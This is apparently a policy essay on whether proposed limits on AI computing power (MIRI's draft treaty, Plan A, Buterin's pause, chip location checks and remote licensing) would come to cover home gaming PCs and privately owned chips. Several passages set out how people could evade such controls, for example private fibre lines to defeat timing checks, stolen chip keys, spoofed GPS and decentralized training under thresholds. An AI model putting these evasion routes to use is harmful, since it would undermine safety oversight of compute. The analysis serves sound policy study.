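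**Cluster size.** This criterion is the most accurate of the six for home users, because advocates see the danger in large amounts of hardware working together. The examples in *Article II* are a rack of 72 data-center GPUs, three servers with eight H100s each in one building, and every supercomputer. No household in the table comes close to the limit. The limit allows fewer chips as they improve, and four Rubins are already just over 16 H100-equivalents.

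The misclassified cases are rooms full of ordinary PCs. A game studio with 150 RTX 5070s would have the computing speed of only about nine H100s, but its 1,800 GB of graphics memory would exceed the memory limit. If 150 people brought PCs with RTX 5080s to a weekend gaming event, the PCs together would exceed the limit on computing speed. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by exempting computers that people use individually, since an inspector can tell a room of desktop PCs from a server room.

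Home users would lose most of this protection if a rule measured sales in the same units. The notes to MIRI's draft recommend that governments monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A DGX Station exceeds that threshold, and so do eight RTX 5090s if the cards count as AI chips. An owner could keep either machine at home without reporting it, but selling it could draw the government's attention.

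## Whether the threshold would fall to reach home computers

The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft leaves home users a lot of room today. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a cluster that is harmless now may not be in 2032. This is why Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on training to come down over the years. The limit would gradually stop working unless governments kept lowering it, and if they did, it would eventually reach gaming PCs.

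*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a co-author of MIRI's draft, distinguishes two problems. The first is that once developers can train a dangerous model with less computation than the law allows, governments have to lower the legal threshold even for data centers they already monitor. The second is that small clusters that nobody monitors become powerful enough to matter. In Barnett's extreme case, one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computing power would then probably be useless.

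### Sixteen H100s against the largest training runs

The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s. Running at half its peak speed, it performs about $8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second and would need about 4 years to reach the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take the same cluster about 1,980 years.

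Now suppose that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of $r$ every year. A gap of size $G$ closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The gap between $10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{26}$ is 500-fold. It closes in about 5.7 years if the computation needed to train the model falls 3-fold a year, and in about 3.5 years if it falls 6-fold. Even then, the cluster would have to run for four years to train it. To finish training within one year, the cluster's owner would have to wait 6.9 years before starting at the slower rate, or 4.2 years at the faster one.

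One reader of MIRI's draft did a similar calculation and decided that 16 chips was too strict. Because the training runs of 2025 hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. A cluster that size would need 50 years to match those runs, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. At 3-fold a year, though, algorithms become ten times more efficient in only 2.1 years, so the higher limit would be safe for 50 years only if progress nearly stopped soon after the agreement began. A co-author replied that they disagreed mainly about the target, because the draft is meant to keep hidden runs below $10^{24}$ FLOP, not just below the largest runs.

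The example ignores memory limits, which would make it very hard to train the largest models on 16 chips. It also assumes that a capability dangerous now will still be dangerous in six years. If defenses improve faster than home computers, governments may not need to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt this because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, make attack much cheaper than defense, and because defenses that eventually succeed may still arrive too late.

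### How fast training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a rate from a 2024 study of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the same rate and adds that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these trends make a given capability almost four times cheaper to train each year.

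Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and compares their scores with their training computation and release dates. On that scale, capability rises by 0.168 units each time computation grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Better algorithms add about 0.297 units a year even when computation stays the same. To hold capability constant, a developer can therefore reduce computation each year by a factor of

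$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

For models that use the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is 9-fold per year, with a range of 3 to 40. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Because the figure compounds every year, these ranges are too wide to justify planning around a single value.

All of these figures may also be too high for small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Researchers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so estimates of progress by date partly reflect the growth in training runs.

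If that is right, a hobbyist gains much less from each new method than a company with a large data center. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the measured progress, even without a ban on research. But the evidence relies partly on extrapolation and ends in 2023, so counting on it would be unwise.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that the next jump will come with little warning. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that breakthroughs that work with far less computation than the largest runs have been rare. The transformer doesn't settle whether to expect one, since it seems to have helped large runs the most.

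### Lowering the limit every year

To give inspectors the same assurance every year, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit as fast as the compute needed for training fell. If that compute fell 3-fold a year, the limit would drop to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. An RTX 5090 gaming card is 0.21 H100-equivalents, so the limit would be just below one card by the fourth year. The table shows how long this would take at other rates.

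| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | 16 H100s close the 500-fold gap | Limit falls to one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 5.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all leading models | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | Barnett, highest estimate | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

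The critics are right that a limit lowered to keep pace with better algorithms would reach good gaming PCs within a few years. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. They want to stop that improvement because they oppose monitoring those computers.

Their draft would nevertheless let officials lower the limit. Under Article III, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored clusters and the list of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the US and China approved it. Article III sets no minimum for the cluster limit, so it would allow the two governments to agree on a limit of one H100 or one gaming card.

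The technical body could also test new AI models to decide where the thresholds should be. According to MIRI, the detailed results would stay secret unless the head of the body thought publishing them would make extinction less likely. The owner of a home computer could learn that the limit had dropped without seeing the evidence. Negotiators could put a minimum in the treaty that only a formal amendment could lower, but that would leave governments with fewer options if a breakthrough made small clusters dangerous.

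Barnett proposes acting before any treaty exists, because untracked chips become more useful as algorithms improve and are hard to recover once people have them. He suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent cloud computing power instead. This wouldn't affect gaming cards if the law defined AI chips narrowly, but it would affect anyone who wanted to buy an H100 for home use.

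Some people who want to halt AI see the same danger as the critics. One writer fears that governments will gradually adopt mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, and would rather dismantle the advanced chip factories now. The writer argues that most consumers would lose little because phones and laptops haven't improved much in ten years, a claim that people who build fast desktops would probably dispute.

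### Restricting research instead

MIRI proposes slowing research that reduces the computation needed for training, rather than repeatedly lowering the limit. If the computation needed for a dangerous model stays about the same, governments have no new reason to monitor clusters of fewer than 16 chips. Home users could keep their machines, and the burden would fall on people who develop and share more efficient training methods.

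According to MIRI's summary, the research restrictions would cover methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research.

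The best argument for this approach is that tens of thousands of researchers are much easier to monitor than billions of computers. But a gaming PC would have to run for years to reach the level at which training requires approval, so its owner could test new methods on small models without telling anyone. Some researchers expect the next big advance to come from this kind of experiment. Inspectors would find out only if the owner told someone, published the method or tried to use it in a large run.

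Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. He says these restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that don't cooperate, or if governments refused to open their secret programs to inspectors. He adds that rules for human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems did research themselves.

It's hard to estimate how much a ban would slow progress. In Plan S, an alternative to Plan A sketched by the AI Futures Project, every major country bans AI research and progress becomes at least ten times slower. If training efficiency would otherwise triple every year, a tenfold slowdown would reduce the gain to about 12% a year, and the 16-chip limit would take 39 years to fall to one RTX 5090. One reviewer doubted that governments could slow research that much without massive AI-assisted surveillance. If that's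 right, the ban would protect computer owners' privacy by putting researchers under surveillance.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A does not include a ban on publishing AI research. A reader asked for one, with penalties for researchers who shared new methods, because the reader thought limits on data centers would not help against an algorithm that worked on modest hardware. An author replied that a ban would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and that restricting speech is generally bad, but said they would consider it if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. The disagreement depends on how likely such an algorithm is, and there is little evidence on small machines.

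### Training on scattered machines

People could also get around a cluster limit by combining many small clusters over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over several clusters, so a company could split a run into pieces that each stay below a legal threshold. In decentralized training, volunteers or paid contributors supply the machines, which might include home computers.

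Both depend on methods that reduce the constant exchange of results between chips. Some let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies. Others compress the results before sending them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundred times less bandwidth between chips. It also reports that startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but that nobody knew whether these methods could keep up with the largest runs.

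Groups have since trained bigger models. *0G Labs publishes verification framework for decentralized AI training*, a company press release, describes Covenant-72B, which more than 70 independent contributors trained through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Contributors deposit tokens and lose some if they submit poor work. BriefGlance's *0G Labs Introduces Verification Framework for Decentralized AI Training* describes the larger DiLoCoX-107B as the largest decentralized model in the world. 0G Labs sells infrastructure for decentralized AI, so it has an interest in making the field look advanced. A parameter count also doesn't show how much training a model received, because a developer can test a method on a very large model without training it for long.

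In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that gives

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times 20 \times (72 \times 10^9) \approx 6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

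This is 0.12% of $5 \times 10^{26}$, so decentralized training is tiny by the standard of frontier companies. The true share depends on how much text the contributors used, and it shrinks as the largest runs grow. But the same run would use about 60% of the compute at which MIRI would ban training, and 60 times the level that requires approval.

Alexander adds that this run used AI chips, just in different places. This is partly because training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1,150 GB for a model of this size. If every site holds a complete copy, each contributor needs 15 H100s or 36 RTX 5090s. Some methods reduce this, but even then few home users would have enough memory.

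Several groups want to use weaker machines for AI training. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the Psyche network, which is meant to use idle hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes splitting training into smaller tasks that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of small actors could train capable models. The paper presents this as a direct challenge to the concentration of computing power that makes regulation through chips possible. If it works at scale, it will weaken the case for regulating only data centers.

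Volunteers can supply a lot of computing power. Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized AI systems, reports in *GPT@home* that Folding@home reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, on 2 million devices during the pandemic. At half that speed, and with no communication delays, those devices would have needed 13 years to perform $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Two million RTX 5090s would take four weeks. On arithmetic alone, Howard's worry about gamers is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that millions of home machines can train one large model together.

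A medium-sized group is a more immediate problem for MIRI's limit. If 70 contributors each had 16 H100s, their 1,120 chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three weeks at half speed. The draft would count the chips as one cluster because the contributors were working together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were.

Barnett discusses several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, as the draft already does, or lower the number of chips allowed. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns that training produces, although skilled users might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for the groups directly. A lower chip limit would affect more owners, and traffic monitoring would affect people who had nothing to do with AI. The memory limit seems the least intrusive, at least for people whose machines don't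 have much memory.

### When the dangerous model already exists

The limit might fall because of leaked models as well as better training methods. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but Barnett points out that someone else can run it on a few. If the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model leaked, governments would have to monitor every cluster large enough to run it, however much computation it took to train.

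The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which is within the draft's memory limit for an unmonitored cluster. They would also fit on two DGX Stations if the machines used all of their memory. Smaller or compressed models need less.

A leak could bring the threshold down to home computers overnight, even without further progress in algorithms. A government that had promised to regulate only data centers might then break that promise, or decide that it was too late for monitoring to help.

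### Plan A's rule for phones and computers

Plan A has a separate provision for consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might barely manage this but couldn't do it secretly.

The estimate averages over many weak devices. Somebody who recruited only powerful gaming PCs would need a much smaller share of the total, though they would still have to work together over home internet connections. A plot involving hundreds of millions of phones would therefore be harder to keep secret than one involving a few million gamers.

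If many more devices existed, a smaller share would be enough. This is why, under the plan, governments could require tradable permits, redesigned chips or both once consumer hardware production was likely to double. If they required both, manufacturers would need permits for ordinary chips but could make unlimited redesigned ones.

Doubling the number of devices would cut the share of them needed from 5–10% to 2.5–5%. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training 3-fold each year, they would also halve that share in less than eight months, or in less than five months at 6-fold. A trigger based on production makes sense only if progress in algorithms slows dramatically.

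Plan A does try to slow software progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a pause in that progress from about 2030, while the world's total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's publication rule also reduces the reward for discovering better methods. But algorithms are hard to contain, according to the plan's own text, and publication would make any improvement available to people with unmonitored machines. If the pause failed, the share of the world's devices needed could become dangerously small even if production didn't increase.

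The provision supports an important point made by critics such as Howard. Enough home computers together could do the work of a data center, so a government serious about limiting AI can't ignore them forever. Under some conditions, a plan that starts with AI chips would also change the price or design of ordinary computers.

It doesn't accept that governments must track who owns each computer, and the permits would apply to manufacturers, not owners. The estimate also implies that a single home machine is harmless, which is a reason to leave owners alone.

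Alexander suggests governments might be able to skip the provision if AI doesn't cause an economic boom. But he expects production to reach the trigger in the mid-2030s even without a boom, and Plan A runs until 2040. Unless growth slows or governments change the trigger, people who buy a computer in the plan's last years can expect either to pay more or to get one that can't train AI.

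## Whether a tracked chip can be controlled from outside

People who argue about "tracking" chips may mean finding out where a chip is, finding out what it is computing, or making it slow down or stop. Each of these needs its own technology, and a government can have one without the others. A government could verify that a chip is in Japan without learning what it is computing. Vitalik Buterin has proposed a way governments could stop most new AI chips without knowing where any of them are.

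### Timing a chip's answer

Location checks depend on remote attestation, in which a device proves its identity, or the software it is running, to someone far away. Mobile networks already do something similar. Each phone sends the network a unique number, and the network can refuse the phone if someone has reported that number stolen. With AI chips, the manufacturer would instead store a secret key on each chip, which the chip would use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm which chip sent a message.

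IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes locating chips by timing such messages. An unsigned implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, fills in the details. The check works roughly like this:

1. A "landmark", a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.
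3. The computer's main processor sends the answer back. It must not be able to produce the signature itself.
4. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.
5. The landmark repeats the test, typically twenty times, and keeps the shortest time, since heavy internet traffic can only make the answer slower.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within reach of all of them.

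If the signal travels at speed $v$ and the round trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark is at most

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. If a query and the chip's answer take 10 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the sender. Light in optical fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km.

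IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. Messages from a data center in Tokyo take 4.665 milliseconds each way, so a chip there is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't be in China. Messages from Shanghai take 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the limit at 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km away. The second result is consistent with a chip inside or outside China, so the owner has failed to prove that the chip is outside, and an investigator has a reason to ask.

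Using the speed of light in a vacuum would make the test harder to cheat, but it would raise the limit for the Tokyo chip to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS tried this with real internet delays and thought the test might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time.

An owner who slows the chip's reply only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away. Speeding up the reply is more useful, and a private fiber line can do that by avoiding traffic and detours. The line can't beat fiber's limit of 200 km per millisecond, but it could beat the stricter limit that the implementation plan recommends, which is based on ordinary internet delays. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with thousands of chips could afford. A laser or radio link could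 beat even the fiber limit, though switching between fiber and laser would use up some of the time saved.

Stealing the chip's key would be a more serious attack, because a computer in Osaka could then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but those tests don't show whether it could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

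GPS would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Researchers have also faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment.

Checking location by timing would also be cheap. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmark servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, would be enough to check that chips weren't in restricted countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each. Even 500 servers would cost $12.5 million a year, about the price of 500 H100s.

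### What the check reveals about an owner

A successful check shows which chip responded, that it was switched on and connected, and roughly where it was. Studies cited in the implementation plan located devices in Europe and the US to within about 100 km, so timing alone wouldn't reveal a street address. Transformer reports that the method doesn't expose the data a chip is processing. But if a registry lists the owner, the government can link the approximate location to a name. Repeated checks would also show when a machine was online, and a sudden change in response time could suggest that someone had moved it.

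Location checks might reveal more about someone who keeps a chip at home than about a data center. The landmarks need the machine's internet address and share it with one another, and an internet provider can usually match a home's internet address to a customer. The implementation plan suggests consulting providers about suspicious results, but only to understand how their networks are laid out. A law that applied these checks to private owners would need to say what other information the government could request from providers.

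The check can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet. Under the plan, owners would have to report events such as resale or retirement, so a chip that stopped responding without explanation would be suspicious. But investigators wouldn't know whether it was in a warehouse, broken, or running on a closed network in another country. The check also wouldn't detect a foreign company renting chips in a permitted country over the internet, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

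Nvidia has developed a version of location tracking that customers could choose to install. According to TRT World, it estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected to offer it first on its Blackwell data-center chips and was considering adding it to older generations. An optional version mainly helps companies that want to prove they have obeyed the rules, because smugglers can leave it off.

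### Finding out what a chip runs

Cloud companies can learn more than their billing records show. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model from measurements of power, network traffic and memory use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works when users disguise their training.

A meter on the chip would be harder to avoid. The H100 has counters for operations, memory access and communication, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to alter them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would add up to less than half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. A meter could show that the owner had performed $10^{22}$ FLOP, but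 not whether the computation had trained a chatbot or produced a weather forecast.

An inspector could learn more without reading everything by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. It can sign a statement about the program it is running. The inspector can then confirm, for example, that a company ran an agreed safety test, without having to see the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the versions on Nvidia's GPUs as suited to jobs that run on one GPU, whereas training a leading model takes thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes another way to collect evidence of what a cluster has done, but it doesn't cover undeclared chips.

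Attestation can also protect users. A participant in an online discussion described using it to chat with the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a company's Nvidia GPUs, in a setup meant to keep the company from reading the conversation. This could ease the fear of having to use AI in data centers, if the user can check the software and the chip has no security hole. The same participant cited an expert who thinks Nvidia's version has probably had little testing and may well have such a hole.

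### How permission can run out

Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme called remote authorization, in which a chip needs renewed permissions to keep working. A government could stop a chip without contacting it by no longer renewing its permissions. This would work on a smuggled chip that a location check couldn't find, because disconnecting the chip from the internet would also cut it off from new permissions.

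One scheme would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance. For an H100, that is about 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a twentieth of what an RTX 5090 gaming card can do. Intel already sells data-center processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but a government license would have to withstand much more determined attackers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. "Currently deployable" means that a working system or prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the ratings most relevant to outside control:

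| Purpose | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chip | Timing its answers with software | Near-term |
| Find the chip | Timing with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
| Learn its use | Cloud records, or recognizing training where owners cooperate | Currently deployable |
| Learn its use | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Learn its use | Cryptographic proof of what a training run did | Requires R&D |
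| Stop the work | A cloud company suspends the customer | Currently deployable |
| Stop the work | Permissions that use the chip's existing security features | Near-term |
| Stop the work | Permissions or off-switches that resist hostile governments | Requires R&D |
| Stop the work | Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |

The ratings measure technical feasibility. Remote disablement also gets a lower rating for political feasibility, "speculative," because few countries would accept foreign control over their computers.

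The mechanisms that allow the most outside control are generally the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the controls would have reached that point between late 2031 and 2034. Chips sold in the meantime might lack them.

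A control can be useful even if it can be broken. A government laboratory could open one chip and rewire it under a microscope, but doing that to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might notice the damage. A software bypass would spread more easily, because once one person found it, others could download it.

### Proposals to put permission in the chip or its driver

A 2023 forum post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, suggested making AI-focused GPUs stop working unless they received a regular "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would stop sending the signal if an owner refused an inspection or couldn't show a complete record of who had held the chip. Nvidia would also make its chips accept only properly signed drivers, the programs through which a computer operates a GPU. The post predicted that Nvidia wouldn't object much, because expensive rules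 would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. A company with 16 H100s would still need the signal but could probably skip the inspections.

One reader objected that the system would disable computers that must stay offline, such as those with classified data, and would give whoever controlled the signal a kill switch for critical infrastructure. The reader compared the system to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let officials decode private calls. The author and another reader answered the first point well by explaining that a permission can be a small signed file that someone carries to the machine, so the machine never needs to go online. The second point is harder to answer, and the author only suggested separate rules for systems that can't use such a signal.

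Gaming cards would be outside this system. Another reader wanted to limit the memory of enthusiasts' cards as well, with a new limit every year. The author was wary because manufacturers would redesign their products to get around any limit and consumers would notice the restriction. But if gaming cards linked over the internet became competitive for training AI, the author thought it might become necessary to end their exemption and limit their memory.

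The 2026 post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes controlling the model instead of the chip. A GPU would not load a model without a safety certificate, much as a browser warns people about a website without a valid security certificate. The check would be in CUDA, the software that programs use to do calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. Because CUDA also runs on gaming cards, this proposal would affect home users the most.

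The author admits that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The check could instead allow only the original version of each published model. This would block copies retrained to remove the model's safeguards, but it would also block a hobbyist's harmless custom version. The author would therefore apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level at which the AI company Anthropic requires stronger safeguards.

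That exemption would be hard to enforce. The software would have to judge from an unfamiliar model's weights alone whether it was powerful or weak. If it let unknown models run, a criminal could disguise a dangerous one, and if it blocked them, hobbyists couldn't run their own. People could also keep an older version of CUDA. The author expects new GPUs to need the new version, but existing cards could still run new models, though less efficiently. Because CUDA's code isn't public, the author built a demonstration on AMD's security technology. The author considers Nvidia's incentives a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

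In *d/acc* (2025), an essay that generally favors technologies that spread power widely, Buterin would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare.

Under one proposal, manufacturers would add a trusted security chip to industrial-scale AI hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures wouldn't name any particular device, so the same three would work on every machine in the world. The bodies therefore couldn't shut down one owner's hardware while keeping another's running.

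This is much better for privacy than the 2023 proposal. An owner could download the signatures anonymously, and no one would need to know where the hardware was or what it was doing. But the scheme treats all owners alike, so hospitals and climate scientists who used the same hardware would have to stop along with the AI companies. Since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could shut down everything by refusing to sign or by losing its key.

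Buterin excludes consumer hardware and rejects kill switches in laptops. His pause could still work because he accepts that 1–10% of the world's computing power would keep running. But if gaming PCs and chips without the security hardware made up more than 10% of the total, the pause would leave too much computing power running to meet its target.

Anthony Aguirre's plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would combine all three powers. Chips could prove their location, and a "governor", by default the company that sold them, would license a limited amount of computation at a time. Once that was used up, the chip would need a new license. Several governors could share the power to issue licenses. Aguirre wants to cover only sizable clusters and expects most consumers to be largely unaffected. But he admits that as chips get faster, the system would cover smaller clusters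 and perhaps even individual GPUs.

The proposals would affect private owners as follows:

| Proposal | What stops a chip | A gaming card | One H100 at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, 2023 | The regulator withholds its signal | Exempt for now | Covered, but unlikely to face inspections |
| Model certificates, 2026 | The model has no certificate | Covered | Covered |
| Buterin, 2025 | Any of three bodies doesn't sign | Exempt | Probably covered, if it has the security chip |
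| Aguirre, 2025 | The owner uses up the license | Exempt for now | Probably exempt for now |

### The gaming cards that slowed down for miners

Nvidia has already sold consumer GPUs designed to slow down for one kind of work. In early 2021, gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum's cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by repeating a particular calculation on their GPUs as fast as possible. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and run it at about half speed, so that more of the cards would go to gamers, and it introduced separate products for miners. A few months later it extended the limit to new versions of several other cards, but it didn't slow down cards it had already sold.

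The mining limit didn't affect people who only played games, and those who couldn't find a card had a reason to support it. People who both played and mined got less for their money. Some owners, including the reader with the home server who avoids Nvidia's cards, disliked the principle more than the slower mining.

Miners tried to remove the limit. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally helped them by releasing a test driver that didn't limit mining on the RTX 3060. Over the next year, programmers recovered more and more of the lost speed on the other cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia that year also demanded that it remove the limit. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limit had little purpose, and a new Nvidia driver removed it the following month.

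So a manufacturer can restrict what a home computer does and later lift the restriction with an update. But this restriction lasted little more than a year against people with a financial reason to break it. Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to restrict, because every miner's GPU did the same calculation. AI training comes in many forms, so a similar limit would probably miss some of it.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

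In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. The GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a shutdown at the wrong moment could kill people. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). Sastry and colleagues had already given a similar warning.

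Reber also objected to control without the owner's consent. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia prefers security software that users control, and it can fix flaws in software more easily than flaws built into a chip.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since customers abroad may hesitate to buy chips that the US government could switch off. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator. The security argument is still sound, because a secret key that can disable millions of chips would be an extremely valuable target, and governments and companies have lost valuable secrets before.

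Supporters of location checks reply that these concerns don't apply to the checks, because a chip can answer a timing signal without a kill switch or a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the checks would be a software update that added no new weakness to the hardware, and notes that Nvidia itself has called them "technically feasible to develop". If a chip doesn't answer, it keeps working, and an investigator questions the owner.

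The reply is right about the technology, but a location check on its own has little effect on a smuggler who is already beyond the reach of American law, so its designers keep mentioning stronger measures. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip that couldn't prove its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in certain countries. The implementation plan suggests slowing or deactivating chips after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has shown that the checks are accurate and secure. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists location checks under oversight and expiring licenses under enforcement, but recommends both as goals for chip security.

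A government could legally separate tracking from outside control by requiring a timing check and forbidding anyone from disabling a chip that fails it. Owners would still have to trust later governments not to change that law, and the change would be easier to carry out if their chips already accepted mandatory software updates.

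## What current law tracks and protects

American rules about who may have an AI chip are mostly export rules, which apply when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Their main purpose is to keep computing power away from China. The Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department's 2026 rules wouldn't affect someone in Ohio who buys a used H100 from a neighbor, though they might well affect a similar buyer in Singapore.

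### Which chips the Chip Security Act covers

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have a way to verify that they haven't gone to China or another restricted country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

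By early December 2026, the measure was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed to go into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made few changes, but the negotiators hadn't released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

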